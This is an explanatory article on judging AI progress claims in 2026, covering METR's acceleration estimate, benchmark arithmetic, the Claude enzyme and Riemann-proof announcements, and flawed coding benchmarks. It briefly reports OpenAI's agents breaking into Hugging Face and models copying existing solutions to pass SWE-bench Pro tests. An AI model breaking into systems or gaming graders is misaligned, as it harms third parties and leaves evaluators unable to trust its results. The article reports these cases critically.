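# Judging AI progress in 2026: how to tell measured capability gains from hype, and a change of trend from noise

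## What "progress" can mean and where the evidence comes from

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means improvement over time in what AI systems can do under stated conditions, which researchers call their capability, and more loosely in what people gain from using them. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then answer questions and write software. With other tools attached, they can also work as "agents" on tasks with many steps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, whose measured performance is at or near the best at a given date. No single method measures how good such a model is. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies keep records of how their own staff use the models, statistical offices ask firms whether they have adopted AI, and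 forecasters check events against earlier predictions. The results often conflict.

Two analyses published in November 2026 gave very different impressions of AI progress. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the magazine Mother Jones, its main finding was that development at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests. Later that month the writer Ramez Naam published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own researchers' use of AI. He calculated that the models reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Someone who read only METR's report could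 conclude that AI was advancing beyond its developers' control, while someone who read only Naam's could conclude that it was unreliable on all but very short tasks.

### Four questions inside one

"Is AI trending up or down?" contains four questions, and a correct answer to one of them can mislead anybody who was asking another.

- **Is the level rising?** Can the best models now do things that the best models of a year ago could not?
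- **Is the rate changing?** Models may be improving steadily, faster than before, or more slowly than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the work of a research institute that tracks AI trends, is an attempt to answer exactly this.
- **Do results match what somebody promised?** OpenAI, for instance, wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. That is a statement with dates on it, which anyone can later check.
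- **Are use and value growing?** Capability can rise while firms hold back, as Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, observed in May after a new record on one of METR's tests.

METR's finding is about the rate of progress at one company on one kind of task. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that the speed-up might hold only for "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not for "messy" ones. Naam's figures in minutes are about the level of capability on messy work at a demanding standard of reliability, and much of the rest of his argument compares them with published forecasts. The two sets of numbers measure different things, so they can both be right. The conflict is narrower and comes from Naam's further claim that, on OpenAI's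 internal work, the length of task AI could manage grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. It is still unclear whether gains on well-specified tasks carry over to messy ones. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on AI forecasting, lists the nature of that gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in the field.

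People also choose their question by temperament. The commentator Richard Hanania says that those who regard AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. The first group ends up asking the question about use and value, and the second asks the questions about level and rate, so they can argue for a long time without contradicting each other.

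### A rising level with a falling rate

The level and the rate are the pair that readers most often confuse. Take an invented index of AI capability, recorded at the end of each year:

| Year | Level (index score) | Rate (gain over the year) | Acceleration (change in the gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 120 | +20 | |
| 3 | 135 | +15 | −5 |
| 4 | 145 | +10 | −5 |

At the end of year 4, a company can truthfully announce the most capable model in history, and a critic can correctly reply that the rate of progress has halved since year 2. A forecaster who had promised 150 by that date would be wrong, even though the level has never been higher. The number of paying users could also have tripled during year 4, although capability grew more slowly that year than in any other year of the series.

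Whether something is accelerating also depends on the scale. Suppose the longest task a model can manage doubles each year, from 1 hour to 2, then 4, then 8. The yearly gains in hours are 1, 2 and 4, which looks like acceleration, but the rate is constant when counted in doublings. For quantities that grow by multiplication, analysts usually measure the rate in doublings per year and speak of acceleration only when the doublings come faster. Much of the public argument about whether AI is "taking off" mixes the two ways of counting.

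### Who produces the evidence

Evidence on the four questions comes in eight main kinds, and nearly everybody who produces it has some stake in how it turns out.

| Evidence | Who usually produces it | Their interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of a model or a discovery | The company that built the model | Customers, investors and recruits respond to a strong first impression |
| Benchmark score | Academics and nonprofits write the tests; companies often run them on their own models | Authors want a test that stays hard and widely cited; companies want high scores |
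| Combined trend measure, which joins many tests into one line | Research groups such as Epoch AI and METR | A clear trend brings attention and funding; the work often needs the companies' cooperation |
| Company-internal data | The company, sometimes with invited outsiders | The company decides what to release, and may wish to impress investors or to keep methods from rivals |
| Success on real work | Companies, from logs of their own staff; outside researchers, from experiments | Companies want useful products; researchers want a clear finding, whichever way it points |
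| Adoption | Statistical offices, consultancies, AI vendors | Statistical offices have little at stake; consultancies and vendors sell AI or advice about it |
| Revenue | Companies, and journalists with unnamed sources | A company that is raising money gains from a high figure |
| Forecast record | Forecasters and forecasting platforms | Reputations depend on how generously one reads an old prediction |

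METR is an example of how tangled these interests can be. It discloses on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and tokens (the units in which companies meter use of their models) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mother Jones adds that one co-author of the Anthropic report declined a job offer that Anthropic made during the project, and that no METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This dependence has not kept METR from publishing unwelcome results. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey behind it was too small and too coarse. The more serious limit is that the company decides what outsiders may see and repeat.

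A company's interests can also conflict. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the November report came out, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and fast progress appeals to investors. Its chief executive had also called in September for an industry-wide slowdown, and fast progress makes that case more urgent. Yet the company withheld the details. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish said they were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap". People can suggest a motive for nearly any finding, so a possible motive is a reason to check the finding rather than dismiss it.

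Critics and reporters also have interests at stake. Naam publishes in a newsletter that depends on its readers' support. Mother Jones discloses at the end of its article that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Convenience, as well as self-interest, shapes the evidence, because people publish what they can count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of the company's own research, warns that the amount of code its teams write is easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress. How often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them would be more useful to know but is harder to measure.

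### The arithmetic of scores and trends

**The logistic curve and log-odds.** Most benchmark scores are percentages, so they can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A common way to model this is the S-shaped logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where p is the success rate and x is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the task. If x rises from −3 to 3 in steps of 1, the success rate goes 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. Progress looks like it is speeding up in the first half of that series and slowing down in the second, even though ability rose steadily.

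Solving the formula for x gives x = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. This is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On this scale, a move from 50% to 73% is about as large as a move from 88% to 95%.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives real scores from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The earlier gain is eleven times the later one in percentage points (42.5 against 3.8), but under six times in log-odds (2.09 against 0.37). The log-odds comparison probably still understates the later gain, because it treats 100% as the highest possible score. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%.

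A **logarithmic chart** gives equal height to equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 minute to 2 is as tall as the step from 10 hours to 20, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. METR's best-known chart uses this scale to plot each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. By Lee's figures, the 50% horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5, a 5,400-fold increase that an ordinary chart could not show legibly. The logarithmic scale also makes large gaps look small. Naam points out that a hundredfold gap between two models is only about seven doublings.

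**Doubling time.** A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. A doubling time of 120 days gives about three doublings a year, or roughly eightfold growth. A doubling time of seven months, about 213 days, gives 3.3-fold growth. The doubling time in days equals 365 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 110 days. The 5,400-fold rise from GPT-2 to GPT-5 is 12.4 doublings in about six and a half years, or one about every six months, which fits the "six or seven months" that Lee cites.

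Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so "twice as fast" can describe a much larger difference than it suggests. A quantity that doubles every 240 days grows by a factor of 2.9 in a year, and one that doubles every 120 days grows by a factor of 8.2 (the square of 2.9, before rounding). The doubling time also determines how long a gap lasts. If performance on the lagging kind of work doubles at the stated pace, a hundredfold shortfall closes in a little over two years with a doubling time of 120 days and in almost four years with one of seven months.

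**Confidence intervals.** A measured value is an estimate from a limited sample of tasks or models. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, was half as long, which is inside that interval. Lee still thinks it safe to call the newer model better, which is reasonable because both models attempted the same tasks and share much of the error. The size of the improvement is less certain. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less in the test could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the test had too few tasks hard enough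 for the model to fail.

The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate for Anthropic as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1.0, which would mean no change, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase, but the size of the increase remains uncertain. The interval also covers only the scatter in the data. The true value may lie outside it if the tests reward the wrong skill or if earlier models were better than their scores suggested.

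### Hype in both directions

Hype is a claim that goes beyond its evidence. Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it was made, not on how startling it sounds or whether it later proves true. The definition includes what *Beyond the AI hype*, by the think tank CFG, calls "AI washing", where firms adopt the AI label with little or no connection to the technology. Claims that AI progress has stalled are also hype when they go beyond their evidence.

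*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a report on the website of the British radio station Coast FM, is a small example of overstatement. It reports that, according to METR, AI "is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of software tasks that models complete at a given success rate. Nobody has shown that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as good at software, let alone at everything else.

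It would be the same mistake in the other direction to conclude that frontier models have stopped improving because they have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024. The scores are accurate, but the test had almost no room left to show improvement. Naam's title also goes too far. It calls the charts wrong, though he allows in the text that they "may be narrowly correct" as measures of a certain benchmark. His figures from OpenAI and Google help show whether benchmark results carry over to research inside those two companies, but they don't show that the benchmark measurements are wrong.

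Opinion can shift further than the evidence supports, even when nobody has made a new claim. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recounts how expectations of very powerful AI within a few years spread through the field early in 2025, after the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before they answer). By the second half of the year, forecasters expected it later than they had before those models existed. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and it named reasoning models as the cause. Forecasters may have had reasons to push their dates back, such as weak results on practical work, but a slowdown in measured capability was hardly one of them.

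## Checking an announcement before counting it as progress

Companies usually present a new capability in the most flattering way, and reporters often repeat the claim before anyone outside the company has seen the evidence. Critics of AI can be just as quick to repeat a study that suits them. The following six checks, made in order, catch the most common errors on both sides.

1. **Write down the exact claim.** "Claude autonomously discovered a new enzyme system" contains three claims: that the system exists, that nobody knew of it, and that Claude found it without help. Any of them can fail while the others hold.
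2. **Separate what somebody measured from what they inferred.** The measurement is usually narrower than the headline.
3. **Find out who ran the test and what help the system had.** Help includes hints from experts, worked examples, repeated attempts and the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory during a test. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, in two different harnesses.
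4. **Ask what was already known.** This covers unpublished work and patents as well as papers, and anything users may have typed into the model.
5. **Look for an outside check.** The checker should have access to the data or files and should not depend on the company for the verdict.
6. **Decide how much the claim should move the estimate.**

An example shows the arithmetic behind the last step. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can do some kind of research unaided, or odds of 1 to 4. A company that had such a system would announce it with probability 0.9, say, and a company whose system needed a lot of expert help might make the same announcement with probability 0.45. The announcement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so the odds double to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. An outside group then repeats the work successfully without helping the system. If the probability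 of that success is 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.04 when it is false, the odds rise twentyfold to 10 to 1, or 91%. In natural log-odds, the announcement added 0.7 and the replication 3.0. A second newspaper story based on the same press release would add nothing. These probabilities are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, but working through them helps the reader consider how likely the same press release would be if the claim were wrong.

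### The enzyme system that a Copenhagen group already knew

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In viruses that infect bacteria, Claude noticed the gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that makes DNA copies of RNA) next to a second gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar row of repeats. Anthropic named the new arrangement ART.

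The scale of the search is well documented, but the laboratory evidence is thinner. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment and found that the repeats give rise to many small RNA molecules. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. They have not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active or that it uses those RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does. Any claim that it edits genes is therefore an inference. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports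 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the "preliminary" finding might be a new gene-editing mechanism.

Anthropic's scientists gave the Claude agents five example reverse transcriptases to start from and ran the experiments themselves. They did not publish their exact prompts, so outsiders cannot judge how much guidance the "high-level direction" provided.

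The fourth check weakened the claim most. The enzyme was already in the literature, as Goel notes, so the new parts were the repeats and the partner gene beside it. Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had found the same systems in 2022 and that his group had identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, adds that a company he had advised filed a patent in 2023 that included the enzymes. His group had used Claude for three years, and he had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the systems. He worries that this material was used to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system,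 that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists could not access them.

The New York Times reviewed Mestre's messages and found signs that Claude had been extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco who had discussed the work with Mestre for years, said that many in the field knew of these systems. Shipman's account is good outside evidence that specialists found the systems before Claude did, but it is not evidence of a leak, and Mestre himself says he cannot be sure there was one. Anthropic also released a comment from the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, who called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", but his comment does not verify how Claude reached the finding.

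The discovery should therefore count for little as new biology until somebody finds out what ART does. Its value as evidence of capability depends on whether Claude had access to Mestre's work, which is disputed. If Claude had no access, its agents repeated in less than a day part of what a specialist group had taken far longer to establish, and that would be impressive even though the result was not new. If Claude did have access, the achievement was closer to recall. The agents' full logs and an outside audit of the training data would do more to settle this than further statements from either side.

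### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

The simplest example of an announcement failing the fourth check came a year earlier, in October 2025. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left many hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks them. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post, and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck conceded that the solutions came from the literature.

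A reader who had written down the claim would have seen that it depended on the word "unsolved", and could have tested it with one message to Bloom. Finding an old proof in an obscure paper, perhaps under different terminology, is still useful work, and Bloom himself had not managed it for those problems. But it is evidence about literature search, and it should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether GPT-5 could prove new theorems. The episode also did not show that AI could *not* prove them, although some people took it that way.

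### What a proof checker can settle

By the autumn of 2026, the largest mathematical claims came with evidence that Weil's post had lacked, in the form of proofs written in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which people write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check each step. A small part of the software, the kernel, does the checking and accepts a proof only if every step follows from basic axioms. Language models are statistical and can produce a convincing argument with a gap in it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the kernel, by contrast, as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless".

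If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement at the top of the file follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the checker. But Lean doesn't check whether that statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, the Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. People often introduce this function as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, but that sum only works where the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. Lean would accept a proof that all zeros in that region lie on some line, but the theorem would be worthless because there are no such zeros. An author can also add the desired conclusion as an extra axiom, so a human has to check both the statement and the axioms.

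On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI's agents resolved a forced version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem allows a smooth force in a proof of breakdown, so the outside force need not disqualify the result. But the result leaves open whether the equations can break down without one.

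Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, so the dispute that followed was about credit rather than correctness. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Their work built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and included its own Lean-verified proofs. Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegation "false and inflammatory". For estimating AI capability, what matters is how close other people already were. Finishing a problem that experts were closing in on is strong evidence of mathematical skill, but weaker evidence than solving one on which nobody had made headway.

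In October OpenAI followed with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier-Stokes result. Many came with Lean proofs, so a specialist only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the text. The others need a traditional referee, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. The total may therefore include wrong results, and readers can't tell from it which ones are wrong. The count also doesn't measure importance, since a minor lemma and a famous conjecture each add one to it.

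### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, and a generalised version on which large parts of number theory depend. There was no readable proof, only Lean code, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. That day, the claim should have been treated as unverified. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* points out that Anthropic had made its stock market debut the day before the note appeared. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive.

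That verdict lasted about a day. On 21 November, the nonprofit Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

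Their confidence rests on checks of each way in which a Lean proof can mislead:

- **Gaps.** Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files, about 17.4 million lines, without an error, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).
- **The wrong theorem.** He confirmed that the proof targets the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. Mathlib's formal statement predates the proof, and Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it, so Alpöge and Claude could not have tailored the wording to suit their argument.
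- **Hidden assumptions.** The proof uses only the three axioms that Lean's users accept as standard.
- **Bugs in the checker.** Several checkers, including some that other people had written independently of Lean's official kernel, accepted the proof. For two of them there are formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. The reviewers also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

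Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, then replicated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Institute will not consider the prize until a qualifying outlet has published the proof, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. That delay comes from the prize's rules, not from doubt about the logic. Another case from the same week shows the value of the machine check. Clubic also reports that Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had written a proof of the generalised hypothesis over twelve years without AI. It had no Lean version, and it was too early to tell whether it held.

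The theorem is as secure as current methods can make it. How much of the proof to credit to AI is less certain, because the evidence is Alpöge's own account. He writes that he chose the direction, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admits that he has not mastered parts of the argument. He is an Anthropic employee, and he did not identify the version of Claude in his note.

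All six checks support the claim that an expert mathematician and a Claude model, in about six weeks of concentrated work, proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. That should greatly raise estimates of what AI can contribute to mathematics. It is much weaker evidence of what Claude could do without an expert steering it, and it gives no success rate, since we can't tell from one solved problem how many similar attempts fail. Understanding of the proof, which lagged behind its verification, has also begun to improve. In his Thanksgiving newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length.

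### Was it a summer of hype?

Two months before the Riemann proof, the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender described a pattern in the year's announcements in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026). A company makes a grand claim, the press repeats it in language that treats software as a person, and specialists later find something more modest, which gets far less coverage. Their examples included Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model outdid most security experts at finding software flaws, the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and a run of mathematical breakthroughs. They wrote that security experts blamed the break-in on OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions. Mathematicians who were at first astonished by Astra's results later found them less new than they had seemed, and some accused OpenAI of plagiarism.

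They also suggested two reasons why companies favour mathematics and programming. Both subjects are seen as peaks of human thought, which helps companies sell the idea of an all-purpose machine. A computer can also check the answers, so companies can tune their systems without paying people to grade each output. Talk of "rogue models", they argued, shifts the blame for a break-in from the company to its product. They advised policymakers to slow down and consult independent experts.

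Much of this is right. The enzyme announcement, which came out a day after their article, fitted the pattern almost exactly. Anthropic's security figures also needed context. Mythos built a working attack on a test version of the Firefox browser, which lacked some of the browser's defences, in 72% of attempts. That rate fell to 4.4% once Anthropic had removed two particular bugs.

The argument is weaker where it treats a flaw in an announcement as evidence that the capability is lacking. OpenAI may have been negligent over Hugging Face, but its agents still had to be able to break in. A proof may deserve less credit if its ideas came from other people, but the model was still able to complete it. Some of that summer's mathematics could also be checked. Anthropic reported a result that Claude produced as a by-product of a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. The result passed a standard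 Lean validation tool, although the mathematicians who examined it were Anthropic's own.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November does not refute Gebru and Bender's article, which made no prediction about it, nor does it make an earlier press release more accurate. But it does rule out the broad reading of their article, that independent experts will always find such breakthroughs to be smaller than announced. Independent experts examined this one, as Gebru and Bender had asked, and confirmed it in a day. They could do so because a computer can verify the answer, a property Gebru and Bender had singled out. That property makes answers easier to train on, and it also makes exaggerated claims easier to expose. The proof does not resolve their doubts about superintelligence, because even a deep result in number theory is not evidence that a system can do everything else.

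### The 95% figure

The best-known sceptical figure needs the same checks. In July 2025 Challapally, Pease and colleagues, of the NANDA project at the MIT Media Lab, wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Headlines turned this into "95% of AI pilots fail".

These are different claims. By the report's estimates, 60% of organisations had looked into custom or task-specific AI tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one successfully into use. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 5 out of 20, or 25%. The other 80% of organisations never ran a pilot, so they had none that could fail. By comparison, about 40% of organisations had deployed general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

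The definition of success was also demanding. Users or executives had to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and return was assessed six months after the pilot. A firm that saved some time but never measured it would not qualify. "Zero return" therefore includes organisations that looked for a benefit and found none, those that measured nothing, and those that never tried.

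The evidence came from interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders attending industry conferences, and a review of some 300 publicly disclosed projects. None of these is a random sample of companies. The report described its figures as directionally accurate and based on interviews rather than company accounts. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations alone, it would represent about three of them, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1% to 16% even if the sample had been random. NANDA also had an interest in the findings, because it develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents and the report recommended agent systems that remember and learn as the solution.

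The study supports only the claim that in the first half of 2025, few of the organisations it reached could point to a clear financial gain from custom AI tools. That finding is plausible, but it concerns use and value, and the study did not measure what the models could do. By the end of 2026, the models and tools it described were well over a year out of date.

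## What a change in a benchmark score shows

Benchmarks measure what models can do more directly than surveys of company finances do, and AI companies routinely cite new records as proof of progress. But besides the model, a score depends on the test questions, the harness, the budget for each task and the marking. If one of these has changed since the last record, that change may explain some of the rise. The same details can hold a score down while models improve, so the questions in this table apply to disappointing results as well as records.

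| Question | How a score can rise without a matching gain in capability | How a real gain can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same set of tasks? | The authors repaired or removed faulty questions | Questions that nobody can pass put a ceiling on the score |
| Is it the same harness? | New software gives the model a better memory or more tools | The harness discards what the model has worked out |
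| Is the spending per task the same? | The model gets a bigger budget or more attempts | The model reaches the old score at a fraction of the old cost |
| Were the questions private? | The model saw the answers during training | New private questions are harder than the old public ones |
| Who ran the test? | The developer reports the best of several set-ups | An outside tester's connection fails and the task counts as wrong |
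| Did anyone check for cheating? | The model copies an answer or gets past a weak test | Testers start to disqualify runs that they used to count |

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. The score compares how many actions a system needs with how many people need. GPT-6 Astra's two scores from September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same semi-private games but different harnesses, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls "Standard" and "Provider Adapter" respectively.

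In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions so that earlier work stays available. On this test, that added memory affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

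OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure and described the benchmark as saturated. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, then compared it with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits this and points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's 99.9% came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The change of harness therefore accounts for about 37 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, and the other 55 are a very large gain under unchanged conditions.

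The Standard harness score is better for comparing models because every company's model gets the same plain interface, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer gets. OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness understated what its models could do. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later confirmed the effect. Low scores on this test in early 2026 were therefore partly due to the harness discarding this information.

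A higher score doesn't always cost more. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. Within the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, and the run cost $38,000, probably because a model that hasn't understood a game keeps making moves. Cost per task is worth reporting next to every score.

### Coding tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies tests that the model cannot see. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a slowdown.

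OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because an older model, o3, had not solved them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so working solutions that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

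OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full 500, and the 362 that OpenAI did not audit may include more. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. A best score of 80.9% would then be almost at the ceiling, and the slow rise would be very weak evidence about the pace of progress.

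But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a parameter from a later release of the software. The tests required that parameter, but the task description did not mention it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what models from three companies knew about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce details of the official solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix and the line numbers. This prior exposure to the answers, called contamination, raises scores without making a model better at unfamiliar code.

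By June, a public leaderboard listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). At that score the model fails 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had rejected. It may have remembered the answers or guessed what the tests required from each project's conventions, or the reviewers may have been too strict, but we can't tell which from the score.

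In February OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, with longer tasks and a public set of 731. Within eight months the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and that a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This lower figure is compatible with OpenAI's because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. Its engineers found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

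Models can also pass sound tests by copying existing solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found models copying solutions from the projects' own records of past changes. A grader that only runs the tests will count such a copy as a success. How evaluators treat cheating can also change time-horizon estimates.

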